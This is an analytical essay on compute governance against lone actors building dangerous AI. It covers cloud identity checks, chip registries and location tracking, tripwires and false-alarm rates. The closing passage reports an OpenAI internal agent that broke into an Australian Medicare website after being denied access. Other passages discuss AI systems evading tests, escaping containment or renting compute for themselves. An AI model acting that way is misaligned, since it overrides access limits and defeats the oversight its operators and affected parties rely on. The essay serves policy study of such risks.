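Someone who wants more chips than they can buy has to rent them, which means opening an account with a cloud company. The company knows how much computing the customer uses and can cut them off at any time. Know-your-customer checks would also require it to find out who the customer is. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed such a scheme for the United States in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, based on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering.

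### How Egan and Heim's scheme would work

The checks would apply only to customers who use a great deal of computing. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold equal to the computing used to train the leading models, such as GPT-4. In 2023, that would have covered a handful of projects. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's chip-hours into FLOP without looking at anyone's code or data. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed does about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 14 million chip-hours.

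The company would usually know in advance that a customer was going to reach the threshold, because an order of that size goes through its sales staff. For customers who buy in smaller amounts, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Anyone who reached it without passing the checks would lose access.

A customer near the threshold would give the cloud company its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and lists of directors and board members. Because people with something to hide often use shell companies, the customer would also give the name, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of everyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it. The cloud company would check these details against government registers, ask what the computing was for, and watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose. It would also keep a record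 of whom it served and whom it turned away.

Cloud companies would report customers to the government only if they matched a high-risk profile. The profile might include companies that are on US sanctions or export lists, have strong ties to a country of concern, or can't explain where their money comes from. It might also include anyone who asks for far more computing than leading models normally take. A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run the scheme. The government could order a cloud company to suspend a customer who broke the rules.

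The history of banking suggests that such a scheme needs penalties. US banks had to report anyone who moved more than $10,000 in a day, but regulators didn't enforce the rule between 1972 and 1985. Few banks complied until the Bank of Boston had to pay $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, but so did evasion, as people split their transactions into smaller ones.

A developer could likewise split a project among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim want the companies to share information about their customers, perhaps through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Antitrust law might restrict this because the companies are competitors. Splitting a large training run would also make it less efficient, since such runs work best on one tightly connected group of chips.

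### What a cloud company can tell from a bill

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) give computing providers four roles: securers, who protect AI systems and the machines that run them; record keepers, who show policymakers who is using large amounts of computing; verifiers, who check what customers are doing; and enforcers, who act against customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues think providers already have most of the information needed to work out how much computing a job has used and whether it is a large training run.

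A cloud provider knows from billing how much computing a customer uses, but it has to infer the type of work from the number of chips, how long they run and how the customer wants them connected. A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the customer orders fast connections between all of them. A company that serves a finished model can use many small groups of chips, with little data passing between groups, and its use rises and falls with demand. Network traffic might also help identify the type of work.

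These signs are only approximate. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer could rent two to four times the computing that the training run takes, because it also needs computing for experiments. A customer billed for 10^26 FLOP may therefore have trained a model with only a quarter of that. Some cloud companies also offer confidential computing, which prevents them from seeing a customer's data, so they can't easily verify what the customer tells them.

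When a customer rents a single server, almost nothing shows whether they are training a model. The server's eight chips are connected whatever the job, and a customer who runs them day and night for a month could be training a language model, running one, or simulating proteins.

### Where the American rules stand at the end of 2026

In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report any foreigner who used their chips to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department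 of Commerce)* (2024) lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. As of spring 2026, cloud companies still had no binding duty to verify their customers, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*.

Congress has concentrated on China. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls on chips to people who rent them through the cloud. It passed the House of Representatives in January 2026, but the Senate hadn't passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily. Two members of the House introduced it in June, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud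 Security Act* (2026).

The government then acted without Congress, through an export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau, or in China, Russia, Iran or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Chip suppliers are supposed to obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

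The rule may not survive in its present form. The Bureau used to advise that renting out computing power wasn't subject to export controls at all, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought a new law was needed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the Bureau has the authority for everything in the rule. The rule also concerns only companies from particular countries. It would affect an American or a Norwegian who rents chips for a private project only if data centres that set up checks for Chinese companies applied them to everyone.

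### A lone actor as the customer

A person with a personal budget wouldn't come near any of these thresholds. The chip-hours below are estimated for H100s running at 40% of peak speed, and the cost is estimated at $2 per chip-hour.

| Use of computing | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of a downloaded model, as in the earlier example | 1.8 × 10^20 | 125 | $250 |
| Eight H100s for a year | 10^23 | 70,000 | $140,000 |
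| A lone actor with $10 million | 7 × 10^24 | 5 million | $10 million |
| 750 H100s for a year (the export rule's threshold) | 9.5 × 10^24 | 6.6 million | $13 million |
| GPT-4 (Egan and Heim's suggested starting point) | 2 × 10^25 | 14 million | $28 million |
| The threshold in the October 2023 order | 10^26 | 69 million | $140 million |

Even the lone actor with $10 million wouldn't set off the 50% warning in Egan and Heim's original scheme. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) later supported the higher threshold of 10^26. They also wanted the government to collect figures on smaller customers every six months, but only as regional totals, in which eight chips would go unnoticed.

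Egan and Heim designed the scheme for leading models and foreign militaries, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. They acknowledge that some dangerous models need little computing, and leave those to other safeguards. They also argue that a threshold covering every AI model would produce too much information to be useful. They expect most customers to be either far below their threshold or well above it, which is partly why it works. If governments lowered it to 10^23 to keep up with better algorithms, most alerts would be false alarms.

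Egan and Heim briefly mention a tiered scheme, which is a more promising way to catch small customers. Everybody would go through a light identity check, and only customers near the frontier would face the full investigation. The 2024 proposal would have created something like the lower tier for foreigners. But a light check establishes who somebody is, and a careless builder has no reason to lie about that. They could show a passport, truthfully say that they were doing AI research, and get the chips.

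A malicious builder would have more to fear from a light check, because the police could later trace the account. Tracing it might help after an ordinary crime or a failed attempt, but not after a superintelligence had escaped. A determined person could also borrow or steal an identity. When the Bureau first asked for comments in 2021, some respondents predicted that malicious users would get around any identity check. Others reported that cloud companies normally asked for little more than an email address and a payment method.

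A lone actor can avoid the cloud by buying a server. Egan and Heim leave open whether their scheme should eventually cover hardware sellers and companies that use their own chips. A chip registry would be another way to reach private owners. The person could also rent abroad. American companies dominate the cloud market, so US rules can cover much of it, but Egan and Heim warn that strict rules in one country could push customers towards countries with looser ones. They would like an international body similar to the one that sets standards against money laundering. Even then, a person who needs only eight chips could rent them from a single company that doesn't check who its customers are, though a large developer might struggle to find 10,000 connected chips outside such an agreement.

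The checks might be more useful against a rogue system than against its maker. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies verify that every customer is a real legal entity, so that an AI system can't rent computing for itself. A light check on small accounts would at least force the system to find a human accomplice or forge an identity.

### Shenzhen University's rented chips

Most of the evidence on detection so far comes from export controls. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services, although US rules prevented Chinese entities from buying them. Issues in Science and Technology reports that this came to light only because Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents.

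The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that before November 2026, US export controls didn't stop data centres from giving such customers remote access. Amazon may have had no legal reason to look for the university, let alone refuse it, so the case doesn't show how well a compulsory check would have worked. It is better evidence of what happens without one. Outsiders found out because the university, a public institution, had published procurement documents, which a private person doesn't do.

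### Checks by companies that sell access to models

A company that sells access to an AI model can notice misuse more easily than a cloud company can, because it runs customers' requests on its own machines and can examine them. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring a government-issued identity document from developers who wanted to use some of its most advanced models. The large AI companies also use classifiers, programs that look for signs of misuse in the requests, and have staff who investigate suspicious accounts and close them.

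In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it had caught a criminal using Claude Code to steal data and extort money. The criminal had targeted at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal used Claude to help break into networks, choose which data to take and write the ransom notes. Anthropic closed the accounts, built a new classifier for this kind of activity and passed technical details to the authorities.

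This shows that a company can find a single user among millions, though the only account of the investigation is Anthropic's own, and the user had already reached many victims. Nobody outside the companies knows how many such users they miss. The criminal's requests were also unusually incriminating. Someone who asks a model to help design a better learning algorithm looks like thousands of students and engineers who ask for the same thing, and most companies want those people as customers.

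A lone actor can avoid such monitoring by running an open-weight model privately, but that model would be about four to seven months behind the latest ones. The checks matter more to someone who needs the latest model or wants to distil one.

### Costs to privacy and small research groups

Cloud companies and their allies disliked the 2024 proposal. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the government it had "grave concerns" about the effects on businesses and on users who want to keep their personal and commercial information private. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers out of American clouds but predicted that the proposed measures would be ineffective. The think tank's objection is the stronger argument against using the checks to stop a lone actor, because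 people may accept some loss of privacy for a check that works.

Issues in Science and Technology replies that identity checks wouldn't let the government see what customers store or run, and that banks collect similar information without anyone calling it surveillance. That is a fair defense of Egan and Heim's scheme, which relies on bills and identity documents. It would be less convincing if governments wanted to catch lone actors, who would use too little computing to be identified by the amount alone, so someone would have to inspect the work itself. Even a modest scheme would leave cloud companies holding passport details that thieves might try to steal.

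The expense would also be proportionally greater for small customers. Suppose a full check costs the cloud company $2,000 (an invented figure). That is trivial next to a $140 million training run and 1.4% of the price of renting eight chips for a year, but eight times the price of the $250 job in the table. Egan and Heim's list of documents is also designed for companies. A student or a group of volunteers has no certificate of incorporation or board of directors, and a cloud company might find it simpler to turn them away, as banks sometimes do with customers who are expensive to check.

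Foreign researchers could have the most trouble. Blaze Media's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026), an opinion column, argues that the Remote Access Security Act goes well beyond closing the loophole for China and shouldn't treat a Canadian researcher like a laboratory linked to the Chinese military. The 2024 proposal partly addressed complaints about cost by exempting cloud companies that followed good security practices of their own. Exemptions would spare many harmless customers the paperwork, but a lone actor could use the exempt companies too.

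## Registering and tracking AI chips

Cloud companies' identity checks do not cover people who buy their own servers. To reach these owners, governments would need to track the chips themselves, which is the purpose of a chip registry. Most registry proposals also limit how much unregistered hardware anyone may keep.

### Why chips are the usual target

Chips can't be copied the way training methods and model weights can. A few factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC is the leading producer. These factories depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. Barnett therefore thinks inspectors could track newly made chips far more easily than chips already sold.

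Most of the world's AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. They say a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with around 10,000. Eight chips in a spare room are less than a thousandth of that number. Unless the seller had reported the sale, the authorities would have to find them through sales records, tips or searches.

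Governments can control where hardware goes or have controls built into the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes both approaches. A registry depends mainly on the first, but several proposals combine the two.

### From the factory to certified destruction

The record for a new chip would begin at the factory, with a serial number and the name of the first buyer. A registry that left out Taiwan would miss the most important factory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement for nuclear power, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections although it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

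Existing chips are harder to track. The draft treaty gives each country 120 days to find every cluster above a certain size and list its location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect. Countries would have to update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a listed chip. An international technical body would have to approve each move.

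A broken chip would stay on the register, and the draft treats it as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. Otherwise, an owner could report working chips as scrap and keep them. The draft also forbids salvaging parts without permission.

The draft also tries to stop owners from claiming that a large cluster is several small ones. Three eight-chip servers in the same building count as one cluster, whether or not they work together, and so do chips in different places if a fast connection links them. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a monitored data centre and use it over the internet.

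Tracking a chip's location doesn't show what the chip is being used for. Scher and colleagues would start with on-site inspectors, because the automatic alternatives aren't ready. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. A meter on the chip could count its operations. H100s already have such counters, but they were designed for debugging, and owners can access them through the chip's own software. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

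### Locating a chip by the delay of its signals

Inspectors can check a register by visiting, but there is also a way to check a chip's position from far away. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so no other device can answer for it. If the round trip takes t seconds, then

maximum distance = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply that arrives after 4 milliseconds must have come from within 600 kilometres. The true distance is usually much shorter, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum and rarely take a straight route. Several servers in different cities each give a circle on the map, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where the circles overlap. Supporters think the method could place a chip to within about 50 miles,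 and that a software update would be enough to introduce it.

An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. The secret key is a weaker point, because someone who extracted it could have another computer reply from the registered address while the chip worked elsewhere. An owner could also disconnect the chip from the internet. Barnett wants governments to require new chips to prove their location in order to function, so that a disconnected chip would be useless.

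Location tracking is better suited to catching smugglers than lone actors. If a chip registered to a Virginia data centre signals from another continent, investigators have a lead. But if a person legally buys eight chips and keeps them at home as registered, tracking will show nothing wrong.

American bills on chip location also focus on smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips, but not on those sold within the United States. Nvidia strongly opposes kill switches and other features that limit what a chip can do, and the bill wouldn't require them. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

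### How many chips a person could keep

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents unregistered. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, and individuals rarely own it. The treaty would also ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Models from before the treaty would remain legal, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

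These numbers fit together reasonably well for today's methods. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, and the owner could then break the law without any inspector knowing. (Scher and colleagues estimate around a week, which assumes the chips run at full speed.) The limit on further training is looser still. The modification in the earlier example used 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of what the treaty allows.

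In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest a limit of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. The difference between eight and 16 matters for someone who wants to run a downloaded model, because the largest open models fit in the memory of 16 H100s but not eight. A person with eight would have to compress the model or choose a smaller one.

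Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't set a number in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want governments to treat high-end AI chips somewhat like the materials for nuclear weapons, by knowing where the chips are and keeping them away from rogue actors. This approach, which they call compute security, would include tracking sales and building security features into the chips.

The most detailed recent proposal is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. Its *AI 2040* describes a future in which the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to *Introducing Plan A*, Daniel Kokotajlo and his team published it in July 2026 as a wish list rather than a prediction.

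Scott Alexander (2026) summarises the plan's rules for chips in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Factories, buyers and data centres would all register with their government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would have to be very secure against hackers. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts about each run, such as its size, and let others verify what code they were running. Eventually, either the United States or China could halt the chips remotely.

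| Proposal | Hardware a person could keep off the register | A person with eight H100s at home |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Up to 16 H100-equivalents | Wouldn't have to register |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Up to eight of the best chips of 2024 | Wouldn't have to register, but couldn't add much |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | No number given | Would probably appear in sales records |
| Plan A, in Alexander's summary | Ordinary consumer devices | Would have to register and accept inspections |

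Plan A is the strictest of the four about small numbers of AI chips, but it would require companies to publish the research behind their models so that no single company or country could get far ahead. A lone actor could also read that research. The plan partly offsets this risk by banning new open-weight models after 2030, which would leave anyone trying to modify an existing model with only old or stolen ones.

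Scher and colleagues would restrict the research instead. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and governments would interview AI researchers about their work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. They include these measures because they admit that the treaty would not withstand a new kind of AI that needed far less computing. Byrnes's hypothetical method, for example, would need 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could supply in about five weeks. The training would be illegal without approval, but the register wouldn't reveal it.

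One commenter on the announcement of Plan A raised the same problem, citing Byrnes, and complained that the plan did nothing to stop researchers from finding a much more efficient algorithm. Someone replied that this was overstated, because the plan does try to slow progress in algorithms. Another commenter thought the danger was small because about 90% of such progress depends on scale. Studies of past language models suggest roughly the same, but they can't rule out a different kind of method, which open research would spread to everyone at once.

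Plan A may never be tried. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that the plan's individual authors give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that their analysis gives such an agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Chip tracking could begin without the rest of the plan. Kokotajlo includes it among the smaller steps to pursue now, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and he thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

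### How tracking could become impossible

Barnett's main worry is that chips will spread too widely for anyone to find them again. Smuggled chips often have no formal records, so investigators can't trace them through sales or bank payments. Some governments may refuse to cooperate, and others may stockpile chips because they expect a future ban. Countries may also keep chips at military sites that they won't open to a rival's inspectors. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the Plan A team had different intuitions about secret projects and still has "substantial uncertainty" about them.

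A registry could list almost every chip and still fail, because its success depends on how many chips it misses. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents (an invented figure) and the authorities found 99% of them, they would miss 100,000. That is about as many as xAI would have needed to train Grok 4 in 100 days, or enough for 12,500 people to have eight each.

Barnett thinks this kind of spread is hard to reverse, and perhaps impossible once it is wide enough. He is less worried about new chip production. Factories could multiply, or somebody could find a way to make AI chips without huge factories, but new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature. He wants to keep production concentrated by limiting exports of the machines that make chips.

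Owners might also learn to deceive the monitoring equipment. If governments stopped trusting it, they could demand to see everything a data centre was running or, as a last resort, have inspectors confirm that the chips were switched off. Switching them off would also end their legitimate uses, making a halt much more expensive. A large developer might avoid registration altogether by spreading training over many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that this could work at extra cost. The paper's recommended countermeasures include tracking chips, forensic accounting, encouraging whistleblowers, and limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters.

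Better algorithms are a more serious threat for anyone worried about lone actors. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, the amount of unregistered hardware that a government can safely allow falls just as fast. A limit of 16 H100s would have to shrink to a single H100 after

ln 16 / ln r years.

That is two and a half years at a threefold yearly gain, a little over a year at tenfold, and eight months at sixtyfold. If the gains continued, a single gaming chip could eventually train a dangerous model. Barnett thinks controls on computing would probably be unworkable by then, and that the progress leading there is almost impossible to undo.

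Barnett says that there is no clear point of no return and that governments might recognise one only after passing it, so he wants them to start tracking existing chips now. He also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large cloud companies. This would do more against a lone actor than most of his other ideas, because the chips that person used would be in a cloud company's data centre. However, universities and small companies would have to give up control of their own hardware, and a private buyer could still look for second-hand chips.

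### The surveillance objection

Several readers of Plan A called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, replies that the United States already regulates drugs such as Xanax and Adderall in much the same way. Drug factories register and accept inspections, pharmacies must show they are secure, and each sale goes into a database that doctors can consult. These rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but they haven't turned the country into a police state. Chip factories should be even easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies.

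Alexander guesses that the chip industry would go from about as heavily regulated as the average American industry to more heavily regulated than 95% of industries. He expects prices to rise by perhaps a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year anyway. He also points out that the Trump administration introduced some similar rules in January 2026, as part of its plan to sell certain chips to China, and that almost nobody complained that the rules would end freedom. Chipmakers must verify who their customers are, make sure that those customers check their own customers, and have an independent laboratory confirm how fast the chips are.

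He concedes that the ban on new open-weight models would reduce people's freedom, and that a government might adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and ignore the parts that spread it.

Alexander's reply is convincing for the plan he describes, in which most inspections happen at factories and data centres, but less so for a registry meant to stop every lone actor. Some Xanax and Adderall reaches the black market despite the rules, and a country can tolerate that, but it might not be able to tolerate a few missing servers if one were enough to build a superintelligence. To find those servers, governments would need to search private buildings, which would make the critics' case much stronger.

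Scher and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that if algorithms keep improving, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor those computers, and that trying to would certainly not be morally desirable. This is one of their reasons for restricting research. But interviewing scientists about their ideas is more intrusive than inspecting a factory, and the rules for pharmacies offer no precedent for it. They acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse parts of the treaty, but answer that superintelligence itself is a greater danger to freedom because between one and ten people might control it.

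### Whether gaming chips can be left out

The surveillance dispute depends partly on whether a law can distinguish AI chips from the chips in ordinary computers. Alexander thinks it can. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper computer doesn't contain one. Joining many weaker chips together works badly, since each has little memory and spends much of its time waiting for data from the others. He says the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers.

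That estimate averages over a great many phones and cheap laptops. A good graphics card is much closer to an AI chip. Nvidia sells desktop cards for AI work that are often within a factor of three of its data-centre chips on most measures of performance. Scher and colleagues say that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their draft counts total computing power, regardless of how the chips are labelled. If a card is a third as fast as an H100, a person could own 48 of them without registering. A gamer with one card would be well within the limit, but a former cryptocurrency miner with 60 would have to register.

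Both sides have a point, because the risk from gaming cards depends on what someone wants to train on them. The cards lack the memory and fast connections that make large training runs efficient, so governments can mostly ignore them if the danger comes from models like today's. But if Byrnes is right that a single gaming chip could train a superintelligence, a limit that exempts gamers would not prevent it, and a registry would have to include tens of millions of households.

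Plan A predicts that consumer hardware will become a problem only if production approaches about twice its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. In that case, it proposes capping and taxing production, or redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI. A redesign would be less intrusive, but it might not last. In 2021, Nvidia restricted how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released software that removed the restriction from one of them. A redesign also wouldn't change the cards people already own.

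Gaming cards will get faster as well. If the price of computing keeps falling by 30% a year, the money that buys a third of an H100 today will buy 16 H100-equivalents in about 11 years. One ordinary gaming computer would then reach the draft treaty's limit.

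## Monitoring for early signs of a dangerous system

Even a complete chip register would show the authorities only who has the hardware. Finding out whether an owner is building something dangerous requires looking for signs in the project itself or in its effects on the outside world. Tripwires are signs of this kind that people choose in advance, along with the response, because a team close to a result it has wanted for years will be tempted to explain an alarm away.

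### Tests inside a project

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed tripwires as a way to shut down a project before its AI became uncontrollable. In its summary of the book, the think tank IEET describes three kinds. Behavioural tripwires are detectors around a contained system that pick up any attempt to get out, such as by sending a radio signal. Ability tripwires are regular tests of what the system can do. The developers shut it down if it gains a new ability, improves suspiciously fast or comes close to a fixed limit. Content tripwires monitor the system's internal processing for suspicious changes, for example in how it represents its final goals.

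A clever system might behave well only while it is being tested. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's notes on the book, therefore describes tests that the system doesn't know about, possibly with "honey pots", baits that tempt a badly behaved system to reveal itself. One participant suggested a simpler method, in which the AI would stop as soon as it was 99.95% sure that it had improved on its objective by 1%, and a person would check the direction before letting it continue. This would cost almost nothing, so even a hobbyist could do it, but it relies on the AI to measure its own progress honestly.

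All these methods depend on the developer's cooperation. Bostrom worried that developers would lose patience if tripwires kept interrupting their work, and would weaken them. At a company, a colleague may be able to object, but someone working alone can switch off the monitoring and carry on without asking anyone. A malicious builder has no reason to install any, and a careless builder might do so only if it were free and easy to set up.

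A tripwire also protects the world only from the project that uses it. According to the reading group's notes, stopping one project's AI may let a less careful project overtake it.

### Capability levels that trigger safeguards

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses "tripwire" slightly differently, to mean an ability that would make an AI model dangerous enough to need costly safeguards. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Karnofsky looks for abilities that might emerge fairly soon, that cheap precautions couldn't make safe, and that have a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

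Of the six he proposes, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, and one concerns persuasion. The sixth, which matters most for a lone actor, is the ability to do all the work of a leading AI company's main research teams at a similar cost. Such a model would give an individual the research staff that individuals lack, although running it on that scale would at first cost as much as employing the staff.

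Karnofsky suggests testing for these abilities with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. For biological weapons, amateurs might attempt a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon, with the model's help. A model that can't answer basic questions about the subject would almost certainly fail this test, so simple quizzes are enough while models are weak. Once models pass the quizzes, only the harder test can provide any reassurance. A model that passes the harder test might still be harmless in practice, but Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger, because no better test is available.

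One person could hardly run such tests, because they require either laboratories and volunteers or hacking experts and organisations that agree to let those experts attack them. A hobbyist could run the cheap quizzes, but these stop being informative at about the level of capability where a system becomes dangerous.

Companies have adopted the idea widely. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind by December 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had done so by the Paris summit of February 2025, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes the frameworks as conditional red lines. The frameworks began as voluntary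 promises, but California now requires large developers to publish one and follow it.

These promises don't bind a lone actor, but they could keep that person from getting a model to build on. Safeguards don't survive once someone has the weights, and the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) also makes this point. A company whose model has reached a dangerous level therefore has to guard the weights and can't safely publish them. If the lone actor modifies someone else's model, the most important test is the one the original developer runs before release, and it would have to cover what the model could do after further training.

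### What outsiders can see

The authorities can't ask for tests on a project they don't know about, so they have to rely on indirect signs.

| Sign | Who has to cooperate | What it would show of one person with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Chip sellers, including second-hand dealers | The sale of one standard server |
| Power use | The electricity company | About 10 kilowatts, day and night |
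| Incident reports | The developer or the victim | Nothing until something goes wrong, and then only if the victim notices |
| Whistleblowers | Colleagues, friends, relatives or suppliers | Whatever the person has told them or let them see |

The first two signs are much more useful for finding a large company's secret data centre than one person's system at home. Ten kilowatts is a lot for a house, but the meter doesn't record what the electricity is for. In 2021, police in the West Midlands of England raided a suspected cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected a lot of heat, and found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin.

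A whistleblower can report things that meters don't record, such as managers ignoring a failed safety test. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess safety risks at large AI developers if they report a catastrophic danger. A lone actor has no employees, but may well have family or friends who notice something. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, worked alone and killed three people with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. The FBI identified him after his brother recognised the ideas and phrasing in a manifesto that Kaczynski had persuaded newspapers to print. Someone close to a lone actor can therefore stop them, but in this case it took 17 years, and Kaczynski had wanted the world to read his views. A relative of someone quietly training neural networks at home would also need to recognise the danger and know whom to tell.

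Companies that run AI models for customers are another source of warnings. Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI models after training, and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. But he warns that this is true only if the company running the model cooperates, and he considers models that people run on their own hardware a gap in coverage.

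### A thousand false alarms

Even when outsiders can see something, they have to distinguish one dangerous project from a great many harmless ones. Suppose that a cloud company has a million customers, one of whom is running a dangerous project. The company has a test that catches 99% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. These figures are invented, and a real test would probably be much less accurate. The expected number of false alarms is

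999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,

and the chance that any particular flagged customer is the dangerous one is

0.99 / (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%.

If each investigation takes 20 hours, the company or the government needs about ten full-time investigators for a year. That is affordable, but investigators who have cleared hundreds of harmless customers may check the next one less carefully. About a thousand innocent people would also have a stranger going through their work. If the company repeats the test every month and flags different harmless customers each time, there will be about 12,000 false alarms a year.

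A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If it were equally accurate, it would wrongly flag only about one of the 1,000 harmless customers flagged by the first, and there would still be a 98% chance that both signals caught the dangerous project. A customer flagged by both would then have about a 50% chance of being dangerous. A much weaker second signal, which catches 90% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, would still reduce the false alarms to ten and raise the probability that a customer flagged by both is dangerous to about 8%.

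Real signals are rarely independent. An enthusiast who trains strange models for fun may both rent many chips and write unusual code. If half the people wrongly flagged by the first test also set off the second, 500 false alarms remain. Requiring both signals also makes hiding easier, since the dangerous customer has to avoid only one of them. If they manage to avoid one half the time, the combined test will catch them only about half the time. And if they use their own server, they aren't among the million customers.

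If one of ten large companies has a dangerous project, the same test would produce fewer than 0.01 expected false alarms among the other nine, and a flagged company would almost certainly be the one with the project. Monitoring can therefore be quite effective against large companies but nearly useless against individuals, even when the test is equally accurate for both.

### How long the Medicare breach went unnoticed

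An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how late a warning can arrive even when a large company holds the evidence. OpenAI had asked one of its internal agents, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. When the agent was denied access to certain information on a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, it broke into the site.

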